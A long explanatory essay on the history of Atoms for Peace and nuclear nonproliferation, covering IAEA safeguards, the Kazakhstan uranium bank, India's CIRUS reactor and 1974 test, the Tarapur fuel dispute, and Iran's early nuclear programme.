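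The worst blow came in 1958, when the United States agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear community of six western European countries, inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the agency's first director general and a former Republican chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, sent angry telegrams to Strauss and Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American member of the board, wrote that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Strauss took Cole's side, but the State Department and Eisenhower wanted a united western Europe with West Germany firmly inside it. They could also point out that Euratom had a working inspection system and the agency had none. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of western Europe for almost twenty years.

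Washington did try to send the agency some business. It let its agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan lapse so that they would turn to the agency, and it supplied research reactors to Finland and Yugoslavia through it. In most cases the agency was the supplier only on paper. Yugoslavia later bought an American power reactor in the same way, because it did not want to be seen buying from a superpower. When a 1978 law required Washington to renegotiate the terms, a delegation of Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors came to Vienna to protest. The director general raised the matter with the American vice-president, without success. The agency was the legal supplier, but it had no fuel of its own to offer instead.

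### The reserve in Kazakhstan

In the 1970s the United States promoted a related idea, that neighbouring countries should jointly own enrichment and reprocessing plants so that each could watch the others. The agency published a detailed study, but no countries took up the idea. Pierre Huet, who had run western Europe's joint nuclear projects, thought governments would share a pilot plant but build their own plants as soon as they saw a profit in it.

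A small version of the pool eventually opened as a stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large power reactor, at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns it and describes it as a last resort for a member that cannot buy fuel elsewhere after its supply fails in exceptional circumstances. The buyer must pay and must have accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. The IAEA (2019) announced that the last shipment arrived in December 2019.

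Nobody has asked for any of the uranium since, according to a statement by the plant in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This is weak evidence against the reserve, which may be worth having even if nobody uses it. The commercial market has mostly been reliable, so few countries have needed a last resort. But the reserve may not reassure a government that fears a political cut-off, because it covers only one load for one large reactor, and the uranium is a chemical compound that a company in another country must still make into fuel rods.

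The site may yet hold more sensitive material. Kazakhstan signalled in May 2026 that it would take Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a government declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where. The government also supplies the design of each plant so that inspectors can decide what to measure and where to put their equipment. Operators then keep records of every movement of material, and the government sends the agency regular reports.

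Inspectors check these records much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They divide each site into areas and calculate a balance for each:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is easy at most reactors, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, and inspectors can count them. It is much harder at plants that handle liquid or powder, where every figure is a measurement with some error. In 1967 the IAEA tested its methods at a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York. Ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel through the plant, and less than 0.3 percent of the material was unaccounted for.

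That was a good result, but a large modern reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the standard error of the annual balance is 0.3 percent, that is 24 kilograms, or three weapons' worth. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 79 kilograms. If they calculate the balance every month, and the error shrinks in proportion, each balance covers about 667 kilograms and the threshold falls to 6.6 kilograms. A government that removed one kilogram a month would still have a good chance of escaping notice, and would have enough for a bomb in eight months.

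This is why inspectors do not rely on the books alone. They fix numbered seals to containers and reactor lids, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened one. They also mount cameras above the pools where used fuel cools, to record what happens between visits. The seals and cameras don't measure the material, but they save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit.

In the last step, inspectors visit, compare the records with what they find, take samples, and replace seals and camera recordings. Governments were wary of these visits from the start. Under the agency's 1961 rules, a government could reject an individual inspector, usually had a week's notice of a visit, and could send its own officials along and choose the route.

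Safeguards are meant to provide timely detection, which means noticing a diversion of enough material for a weapon before the government can finish building it. The agency bases its schedule on how long the remaining work would take. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium still inside used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. The one-month goal is the weakest because, by the agency's own estimate, a prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Safeguards can warn other governments of a diversion but can't physically stop it.

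### One reactor at a time

In 1958 the agency's board rejected, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to put off creating an inspection division. The Soviet Union voted with India. It had little reason to help build an inspection system that, after the deal with Euratom, would not reach West Germany.

Canada and Japan got around the deadlock in 1959. Canada in effect donated the uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked the agency to inspect it. General inspection rules followed in January 1961, but only for reactors under 100 megawatts. The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a very small research reactor in Norway. To answer the complaint that only weak countries had to accept inspection, the United States offered four of its own civilian reactors for inspection.

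The Soviet Union changed its position in June 1963. Its delegate voted to extend the rules to reactors of any size and told a startled board that his government had always regarded inspection as the agency's most important task. Fischer offers several explanations, including the better relations that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet experience with China, which turned hostile after Moscow had helped its bomb programme. He gives the most weight to fear of a West German bomb, and there is good evidence for that. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspection if West Germany would do the same.

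With both superpowers behind it, the agency extended its rules to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. By mid-1970 its board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 68 research reactors, ten power reactors and four other plants. But each agreement applied only to a particular plant or shipment, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another, which it had built itself or bought elsewhere, that was never inspected.

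Safeguards were also hard to apply to knowledge. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The agency's agreement covered the equipment, and for twenty years it would also bring under inspection any plant that Brazil built using essentially the same process. The German enrichment method proved uneconomic, but it used uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that centrifuges also need. Fischer mentions reports that Brazilian engineers applied what they had learned to a separate centrifuge programme that was not under inspection.

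### The bargain of 1970

The NPT, in force from March 1970, closed the gap between inspected and uninspected plants for the countries that joined. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The rest promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, whoever had supplied it.

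In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under the 1955 agreements, access to American technology had been a favour that the United States could put conditions on and withdraw. Article IV gave recipients grounds to call it an entitlement.

Governments disagree about how far the entitlement goes. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran and many developing countries argue that a right to peaceful nuclear energy must include making the fuel. The United States has argued that the treaty does not create a right to any particular technology, and that suppliers may refuse to sell what they consider dangerous. Since the 1970s the main exporting countries have coordinated their refusals. The treaty allows a member to enrich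 uranium under inspection, which the American plan of 1946 would have forbidden. The member may then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

Bhabha's old complaint about unequal inspection applied more strongly to the treaty, because the inequality was now permanent and explicit. The five nuclear powers later opened some of their civilian plants voluntarily. Among the other countries, those with the most advanced industries bargained hardest. As a committee worked out the standard inspection agreement in 1970 and 1971, Japan and the European members of Euratom, worried about industrial secrets as well as cost, insisted that inspectors on routine visits go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. They also delayed ratifying the treaty until they knew what inspections they would face. The European governments at first wanted the agency only to spot-check Euratom's inspectors, but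 settled for joint inspections.

### What Iraq had not declared

Routine inspections under the new system covered what a government had declared. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspectors at its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council let the agency search anywhere in Iraq, and its teams found a large enrichment programme that Iraq had never mentioned. The main method used giant electromagnets, as one of the plants at Oak Ridge had during the Second World War. Other countries had abandoned it as inefficient, so export controls barely covered it. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited.

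Iraq had also planned to use material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium for a single bomb from research reactor fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union. The fuel was under safeguards, but Iraq hoped to finish quickly. The bombing of January 1991 stopped the work. Accounting would probably have revealed the loss at the next inspection, but perhaps too late to prevent Iraq from making the bomb.

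The agency could already request special inspections beyond the agreed points, but it had never done so to look for undeclared sites. After 1991 it began analysing satellite images, intelligence from governments, and dust wiped from surfaces, which can reveal enrichment years later. The board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A country that signs it must report much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit such places, usually on 24 hours' notice.

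This changed what inspectors try to establish, from whether all the declared material is there to whether the declaration is complete. They can never prove that no hidden plant exists, but a government that builds one now has to hide its suppliers, workshops and traces of dust as well as the plant. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long refused.

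### Promoting and policing

American officials saw in the 1950s that the agency's two tasks conflicted. The more reactors it helped spread, the more there would be to inspect and the more people would know how to make plutonium. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace for this reason. He thought it should not, because suppliers less worried about weapons would take its place.

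Critics of the agency add that an organisation that exists partly to encourage nuclear power may be slow to announce that one of its clients is cheating. The US Congress accepted a similar argument about its own Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, when it abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body. In 1994 the IAEA's members adopted a convention that requires each country's nuclear safety regulator to be separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. An Austrian environment minister once proposed that the IAEA leave Vienna unless it dropped promotion from its statute.

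The case for keeping promotion and inspection together is mainly political. Most members have no power reactors and joined for help with medicine, farming and training, which was worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s. Without it they would be paying for an agency that inspects them and exempts the nuclear powers. The critics have a stronger point about the assistance itself, because the board soon decided that ordinary technical help was not an "agency project" under the statute and so did not require inspection. Most of that help was harmless, but training in a reactor laboratory can matter more to a weapons programme than a few kilograms of fuel. The inspectors' record in Iraq does not show that promotion made them lenient. They missed the weapons programme mainly because they had been allowed to see only what Iraq declared.

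### What the agency's inspectors could do that American ones could not

By late 1960 American inspectors were responsible for 62 facilities in 23 countries, more than the agency would cover for years. When the United States began handing this work to the agency after 1963, every recipient except Japan objected strongly, according to Fischer. They were used to the Americans and did not want inspectors who might come from a hostile country. They accepted the change because they still needed American fuel. International inspection therefore spread partly because of the same bilateral fuel supply that had undercut the agency's pool.

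The agency had a wider reach than American inspectors, who could look only at what America had supplied. Under the NPT it could also ask about a French-supplied reactor or a home-built plant, and its agreement did not expire with a fuel contract. Moscow would not have taken an American inspector's word about West Germany, but it could accept the findings of an agency in which it had a seat on the board and nationals on the staff.

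The IAEA was weak because it had nothing to withhold. A supplier that finds cheating can stop the next load of fuel, while the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear powers can veto action. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency demanded a special inspection the next year, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider, with China abstaining, and imposed no sanctions.

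## India: a reactor supplied on a promise, and the test of 1974

Critics of Atoms for Peace cite India most often, because it made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor it had promised to use peacefully. Canada supplied the reactor as development aid, not strictly speaking under Atoms for Peace, and the United States sold India the heavy water needed to run it.

Homi Bhabha, who fought the inspection clauses in the IAEA's statute, also ran India's Department of Atomic Energy and dealt directly with foreign suppliers. He had studied at Cambridge and knew the heads of the British and Canadian nuclear laboratories, according to the historian Jayita Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022). In late 1954 the British gave him drawings for a 1-megawatt research reactor and enriched fuel to run it. Indian engineers built the reactor, Apsara, and started it in August 1956. It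 was useful mainly for training.

### Canadian aid and American heavy water

Bhabha also wanted a larger reactor, and Canada had a suitable one to copy. Its NRX research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, ran on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow the neutrons. On 28 April 1956 Canada and India agreed to build a 40-megawatt version at Trombay, near Bombay.

Canada's contribution came through the Colombo Plan, a scheme launched in 1951 for economic and technical aid within the Commonwealth. Canada paid for the design, manufacture and supervision of the work, and India provided the site, labour and local materials, according to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). Canada also agreed to train the staff. The reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), so India paid nearly half.

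The United States took part by selling heavy water. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) had already approved 10 short tons for India, and on 11 January 1956 it approved another 11 at $28 a pound. At that price, all 21 tons would have cost about $1.2 million. Sarkar writes that this water was for Zerlina, a small experimental reactor, but the Commission's minutes list it for an "NRX-type reactor", which describes the Canadian one. The Canadian reactor took the name CIRUS, for Canada, India, Reactor and United States.

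The heavy water was therefore part of Atoms for Peace, as were the training of Indians at American laboratories and, later, the Tarapur power station. The CIRUS and Apsara reactors were not. However, because heavy water is not fissile material, the Commission could sell it under an ordinary contract, without the agreement for cooperation that Congress required before exports of reactors or enriched fuel. Strauss hoped the sale would lead to wider collaboration with India.

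The odd result was that India accepted none of the controls Israel had accepted in its 1955 agreement, even though India's reactor could make enough plutonium for a bomb every year and the type covered by Israel's agreement made hardly any.

### What India had promised

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor, and whatever the reactor produced, for peaceful purposes only. It promised the United States that it would use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The American diplomat Schneider quoted this wording on the day of the test, in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). The Commission's only other condition was that the water stay in India. Neither supplier obtained a right of entry for international inspectors, and neither defined "peaceful".

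The IAEA did not exist when India signed, which partly excuses the lack of inspection. But Canada had a second chance to require it, because the 1956 agreement had left open who would supply the fuel, and by early 1960 the reactor was nearly ready. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records the terms Canada then obtained, as an American official, Robert Winfree, learned them. A Canadian diplomat had shown him a confidential letter to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru.

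Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep the records, inspect itself and check the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, and the Canadians acknowledged that nobody could distinguish it from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor. India could sell Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium if it wished, and Canada had first refusal on any that India did not want, so India was free to keep all of it.

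Winfree replied that he thought the Canadians had no safeguards. The diplomat, Harry Williamson, told him off the record that he disagreed completely with the terms, though three days later he thought "no safeguards" too harsh. He explained that the state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited had negotiated the terms with Bhabha before the foreign ministry knew. Canada also feared that if it refused, India would fill the reactor entirely with Indian fuel and run it without Canadian advisers. The reactor might then fail and embarrass Canada. By 1960 Canada had put so much into the project that it was afraid to use its remaining leverage.

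The missing definition caused more trouble than either supplier could have expected in 1956. In 1957 the United States began Project Plowshare, which studied the use of nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and release natural gas. The Soviet Union had a similar programme. The NPT of 1968 promised its members the benefits of peaceful explosions but allowed only the nuclear powers to carry them out, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. India refused to sign the treaty and insisted on its right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes.

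The suppliers tried to settle what counted as peaceful use before India tested anything. In 1970 the United States warned India in writing that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi along similar lines in 1971, and she declined to discuss what she considered a hypothetical case. The suppliers were right on the substance, because nobody can build a peaceful explosive without learning to build a bomb. But India had a contractual defence, because it had accepted a vague phrase in 1956 and one side cannot narrow such a phrase fifteen years later by announcing its own interpretation.

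### From the reactor to the explosion

CIRUS started in July 1960. Many of the people who worked on the programme had trained at Chalk River or at Argonne and other American laboratories. By the usual count, more than a thousand Indians had studied or worked at American nuclear installations by 1974.

India also needed a way to extract plutonium from the used fuel. Scientists had published much of the chemistry at the Geneva conference of 1955, but building a working plant required detailed engineering. In 1959 Bhabha bought designs from Vitro International, an American firm whose parent company had helped build the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The designs were for a plant using the Purex process, a solvent method that the United States used to extract plutonium for its own weapons. The architect of the new American embassy in New Delhi had introduced the two sides. Sarkar describes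 the sale as legal and uncontroversial at the time.

Indian engineers adapted the designs and finished the plant at Trombay in February 1964. Bhabha said at its inauguration that Indian scientists and engineers had designed and built it entirely, which was true of the construction but not the design. Because India had built the plant itself, no supplier had a right to inspect it. It processed its first radioactive fuel in May 1964.

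By the middle of that year India had also replaced the Canadian fuel in CIRUS with its own. Bhabha argued that this ended Canada's control over the fuel. The switch may have ended the audit, which covered only plutonium from Canadian fuel, but the 1956 promise still applied to the reactor and everything it made.

American intelligence analysts also noticed that India was changing the fuel in CIRUS every six months, which they considered too often for that kind of reactor. When plutonium stays in a reactor for long, it absorbs more neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium-240, an isotope that releases stray neutrons and can make a bomb go off too soon. Weapon makers therefore take the fuel out early. The analysts allowed that research and training might explain the schedule, but it also suited a weapons programme. Running 70 percent of the time, CIRUS would make about 5 kilograms of plutonium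 in six months.

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Nehru had died that May, and his successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, allowed preliminary work on a peaceful nuclear explosion. Indian scientists continued it on and off for the rest of the decade. Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS in June 1968 found data that suggested India was working towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator judged that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and explain the loss as scrap.

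That year Indian physicists also started Purnima, a small plutonium-fuelled assembly that let them measure how a fast chain reaction develops, and Gandhi authorised them to prepare a device. They exploded it under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on 18 May 1974. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said its force was equal to about 12,000 tons of TNT, a figure many foreign analysts thought too high.

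The test surprised Washington. That day, Schneider concluded that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, the United States had a problem with India. He also reviewed what Indian officials had said about their plans and found no deceit. Gandhi had said a year earlier that her government was studying nuclear explosives.

### How much the outside help was worth

Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2006 that Canada, more than any Indian scientist, was "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". Gary Milhollin, in the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, called India the only country to have exploded a bomb made from "peaceful" imports. Both have a strong case on the plutonium, since Canada supplied the reactor that made it, the United States the heavy water, and an American firm the plans for the plant that extracted it.

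Sarkar gives more credit to the Indians and their method. They bought from several countries at once so that no supplier could control them, and they built as much as they could themselves in order to learn. They made the fuel for CIRUS, built the reprocessing plant and designed the device. India also had other possible suppliers. France shared Bhabha's dislike of inspection and was willing to sell India power reactors without it, and a German firm sold India a heavy-water plant that opened in 1962.

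A rough comparison with Dhruva, India's next plutonium reactor, suggests that Canadian help saved India perhaps five to ten years in getting its first plutonium. Indian engineers designed Dhruva themselves and began building it in the 1970s. It started in August 1985, after roughly a decade, but vibration damaged its fuel so badly that it did not run properly for some time. The engineers already had experience running CIRUS, so a similar project in 1956 would probably have taken at least as long.

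CIRUS saved India less time in reaching a test. India had the means to separate plutonium by 1964, and Bhabha claimed at the time that it could explode a device within 12 to 18 months of a decision. A 1963 American estimate put the earliest date at 1967 or 1968. The test came only in 1974, because Indian leaders hesitated and the physicists still had to design the device. Without CIRUS, India might have been ready a few years after 1974 or much later, depending on how hard its government tried.

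### The suppliers respond

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it permanently in 1976. It had been building two power reactors in Rajasthan under an agreement of December 1963. Unlike the terms for CIRUS, that agreement provided for outside inspection, which the IAEA later took over. After the test, Canada also wanted India to commit its other plants to peaceful use. India refused, accepted an expensive delay to the second reactor, and finished it alone.

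In 1975 seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting privately in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, require a recipient to promise explicitly not to use what it receives for any nuclear explosive device, which would have ruled out India's defence that its explosion was "peaceful". They also require IAEA inspection of the supplied items and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government enforces them through its own export laws. The group did not make inspection of all a recipient's nuclear plants a general condition of supply until 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq.

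The United States went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. A country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state would have to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards, before it could receive American reactors or fuel. If it exploded a nuclear device, American nuclear exports to it would stop. The President could waive these rules, and Congress could overrule him. Paul Leventhal, a former Senate aide who worked on the issue, writes in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005) that Congress would not have passed the law without the discovery that American heavy water had helped to make the plutonium in CIRUS.

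The new rules reduced India's electricity supply. In the early 1980s India left a finished power reactor at Madras idle for two years, because openly importing heavy water would have meant accepting limits on how it used the reactor. Even the Soviet Union now attached conditions, and IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 17 November 1977 Between the Agency* and India provides for inspection in connection with Soviet heavy water. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*, India arranged secret shipments of Chinese, Soviet and Norwegian heavy water in the 1980s to help start the Madras reactors and Dhruva without inspection. Milhollin thought supplier controls had held India back until 1986. CIRUS kept making plutonium throughout this period because it needed nothing more from abroad.

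### Tarapur: who depends on whom

India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, north of Bombay, was meant to be harder to use for weapons. When India asked for bids in 1960, American officials suspected that Bhabha wanted to keep the option of a bomb. They preferred to sell light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and need enriched uranium. These reactors also make plutonium, but after normal running it is poorly suited to weapons, and the operators have to shut the reactor down to change the fuel, which an inspector would notice. India could not enrich uranium, so it would also need American fuel for as long as the station ran.

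Historians disagree about this motive. In earlier histories of India's programme, George Perkovich and Itty Abraham treat Tarapur mainly as a sale, and Abraham stresses the hopes of American firms. Sarkar points to officials who worried that India would answer a Chinese bomb with its own and who wanted to limit India's plutonium. She uses documents to make a good case that both motives mattered.

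Bhabha resisted inspection, and France had offered him natural-uranium reactors without it. He gave way because of money. He told a French minister that he preferred whichever reactor he "did not have to pay for", and the United States was offering a loan of more than $70 million with no repayment of principal for ten years. In the agreement of August 1963 he accepted American inspection, which the IAEA took over in 1971. The United States promised to supply the fuel for thirty years, and India agreed to use no other.

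India kept these terms. Nothing from Tarapur went into the 1974 device, and the inspectors stayed. But the 1978 Act required inspection of all India's plants, including CIRUS, and after a grace period this requirement applied to Tarapur's fuel as well. India replied that the United States had signed a thirty-year contract and could not add a condition by passing a law. The United States held that a government that had just used one set of peaceful supplies for an explosion should not expect more.

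In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by then licensed American nuclear exports, unanimously refused to license two shipments of fuel. Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block him, but the Senate let the fuel go by 48 votes to 46. Carter wanted India's goodwill after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He also had to consider that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India could claim to be free of its own obligations under the contract. The United States would then risk losing control over the used fuel in Tarapur's storage pools, which India needed American consent to reprocess and which contained enough plutonium for many weapons.

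The two governments settled in 1982, and France took over as supplier under the old conditions. France stopped supplying fuel when the agreement ended in 1993, but India voluntarily kept Tarapur under inspection, and China and then Russia supplied the fuel. Russia sent its shipment in 2001 over the objections of most of the Suppliers Group, which shows that the strength of a threat to withhold fuel depends on agreement among all the countries that can supply it.

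### The American exception

India tested five more devices in May 1998, this time calling them weapons. By 2005 the United States wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and India was short of uranium. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to reopen civilian nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones, and continue its voluntary halt to testing.

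Congress exempted India from the full-scope rule in December 2006. The Suppliers Group, which had formed because of India's test, made its own exception in September 2008, and the United States and India signed their agreement the next month. India offered 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors for inspection but excluded the other eight, a fast breeder reactor and its military plants.

Supporters argued that thirty years of refusal had not changed India's policy, and that some inspection was better than none. They also noted that India, unlike Pakistan's A. Q. Khan, had not passed weapons technology to others. Critics replied that India would keep its weapons and still get the trade that countries such as Japan and Brazil had given up weapons for. They also pointed out that India could burn imported uranium in its power stations and save its own scarce uranium for bombs. Both sides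 seem partly right, since the exception gave inspectors more reactors to visit but weakened the rule for everyone else. China soon agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, also outside the full-scope rule, and justified them as part of an older deal.

The negotiators also had to deal with CIRUS, which by then had made much of India's weapon plutonium, according to a Dawn report from the time of the talks. Cirincione thought Canada had a special responsibility and could help decide whether the deal survived. India promised to close the reactor rather than open it to inspectors, and closed it in 2010, according to the National Security Archive. The promise of 1956 lasted for the reactor's whole life, and no supplier got back any of the plutonium.

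Tarapur also shaped the new agreement. The United States kept the right to stop cooperation and ask for its supplies back, notably if India tested again. But Indian negotiators, who remembered the 1970s, got the United States to commit to helping India build up a fuel reserve and to bringing in other suppliers, such as Russia and France, if deliveries were interrupted. A larger reserve would let India withstand an American cut-off for longer.

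Canada also resumed nuclear cooperation with India, signing a new agreement in 2010. The text, which appears in the Government of India's *Agreement Between the Government of the Republic of India and the Government of Canada* (2023), limits cooperation to peaceful, non-explosive uses. The two governments then argued for years about how to track Canadian uranium in India. According to GPS Daily, Canada wanted to monitor its exports itself, India refused, and they settled on a joint panel. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission now allows exports only to Indian sites that the IAEA inspects.

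## Iran: an American reactor, a lost fuel supply and enrichment at home

Iran's first reactor, unlike India's CIRUS, came directly from Atoms for Peace. In August 1953, four months before Eisenhower's speech, the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister and strengthen the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. In 1957 the United States and Iran signed an agreement for cooperation. It provided for technical help, joint research and the lease of enriched uranium, according to Nikou (2010), in *Iran Primer*.

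The reactor took another ten years. The Shah ordered a nuclear research centre at Tehran University in 1959 (Jahanpour 2007, *Chronology of Iran's Nuclear Programme, 1957-2007*). In 1967 the United States delivered a 5-megawatt research reactor, 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched fuel and hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material by remote control (NTI, *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*).

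The reactor was a poor source of bomb material. Its first fuel contained about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a fifth of what the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon, and the reactor made almost no plutonium. Even on the 20 percent fuel it used later, American estimates from 1954 imply that it would make about 0.1 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate it would need more than 200 years to make 8 kilograms, the IAEA's figure for one plutonium weapon. Iran signed the NPT on the day the treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material.

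### The Shah's engineers

For nearly a decade Iran could barely use the reactor because it had too few experts, according to Wesolowsky (2015). After the oil price rose in 1973, the Shah had the money to change that. He set up the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, ordered power reactors from West Germany and France, and paid foreign universities to train staff.

In 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to take up to 54 Iranian master's students, Bonsey reported at the time in *MIT Faculty Seeks Powers of Review After Iran Contract*. Student protesters quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Student Coalition Attacks Nuclear Training* said Iran would pay $10,000 a year for each student, about $1 million in all. The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper, put the payment at more than half a million dollars, for extra professors and classrooms. The students promised to work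 for the Atomic Energy Organization for at least two years. MIT had already finished its normal admissions, so a professor, Kent Hansen, flew to Tehran and chose them from a group that the Iranian government had selected.

A student referendum opposed the programme, and the faculty debated it at three meetings. Noam Chomsky, the linguist, called it "leasing the nuclear engineering department to the shah". Hansen insisted that MIT had not lowered its standards. The programme ended when the Shah fell in 1979, and some students went home. Several became key figures in Iran's nuclear programme, according to a Boston Globe investigation summarised in Physics Today's *Iranian Nuclear Scientists Studied in U.S* (2007). Ali Akbar Salehi, who took a doctorate at MIT in 1977, later ran the Atomic Energy Organization. In 2015 he negotiated limits on Iranian enrichment with the American energy secretary,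 Ernest Moniz, a former MIT professor.

The Shah also wanted to decide what happened to the fuel, so Iran was resisting dependence on foreign suppliers before any of them let it down. In talks over a new agreement, the United States asked for a veto on reprocessing any fuel that it supplied or that Iran used in American reactors. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations in 1970s Featured Shah's Nationalism and U.S. Weapons Worries* (2009), the Shah cited Iran's national rights as an NPT member, much as the Islamic Republic does now. The two sides agreed on a text in 1978, but the revolution came before it took effect.

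### What Iran lost after 1979

Iran ended some of the cooperation itself. The revolutionary government cancelled or stopped paying for much of the Shah's programme, and the German company building two power reactors at Bushehr left in 1979. That November, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The United States cut off nuclear cooperation, including new fuel for the research reactor.

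Iranian leaders later decided that they wanted nuclear power after all, but had trouble buying it. The Shah had lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and acquired the right to a tenth of its output. France refused to deliver the uranium, and the two governments reached a financial settlement in 1991. West Germany declined to finish Bushehr, which Iraq had bombed during its war with Iran. In 1983 the United States persuaded the IAEA to drop plans to help Iran produce uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.

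Argentina eventually replaced the fuel for the research reactor. In 1987 its state company INVAP contracted to convert the core from highly enriched uranium to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. A supply agreement between the IAEA, Argentina and Iran covered 115.8 kilograms of uranium, most of it in 65 standard fuel elements. The United States did not object to the conversion but did object to other sales. Under American and Israeli pressure, Argentina stopped a shipment of another small reactor to Iran in February 1992 and later agreed to compensate Iran, according to JTA's *Argentina to pay fine to Iran for canceling nuclear contract*.

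The new fuel arrived in 1993. In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Davenport (2026) of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, estimates that the reactor uses 5 to 7 kilograms a year. At 7 kilograms a year, the Argentine uranium would have lasted until about 2009, when Iran said it was running out. Much of the detail below on the 2026 talks also comes from Davenport (2026).

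Iranian officials conclude from these years that Iran has to make its own fuel, because foreign governments took its money and withheld what it had paid for. They have a fair case on the facts, though they tend to leave out the contracts that Iran itself cancelled and the Argentine fuel that arrived.

### The centrifuges from Pakistan

Iran's secret activity during the same period is harder to reconcile with the argument. In 1987, the year of the contract with INVAP, Iranian officials bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from the network of A. Q. Khan. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, used them for Pakistan's bomb, and then sold them to other countries. In 1993, when the Argentine fuel reached Tehran, Iran allegedly paid the network $3 million for 500 unassembled centrifuges of the first Pakistani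 type and designs for a better one. The figures are from NTI's *Iran Nuclear Facilities*.

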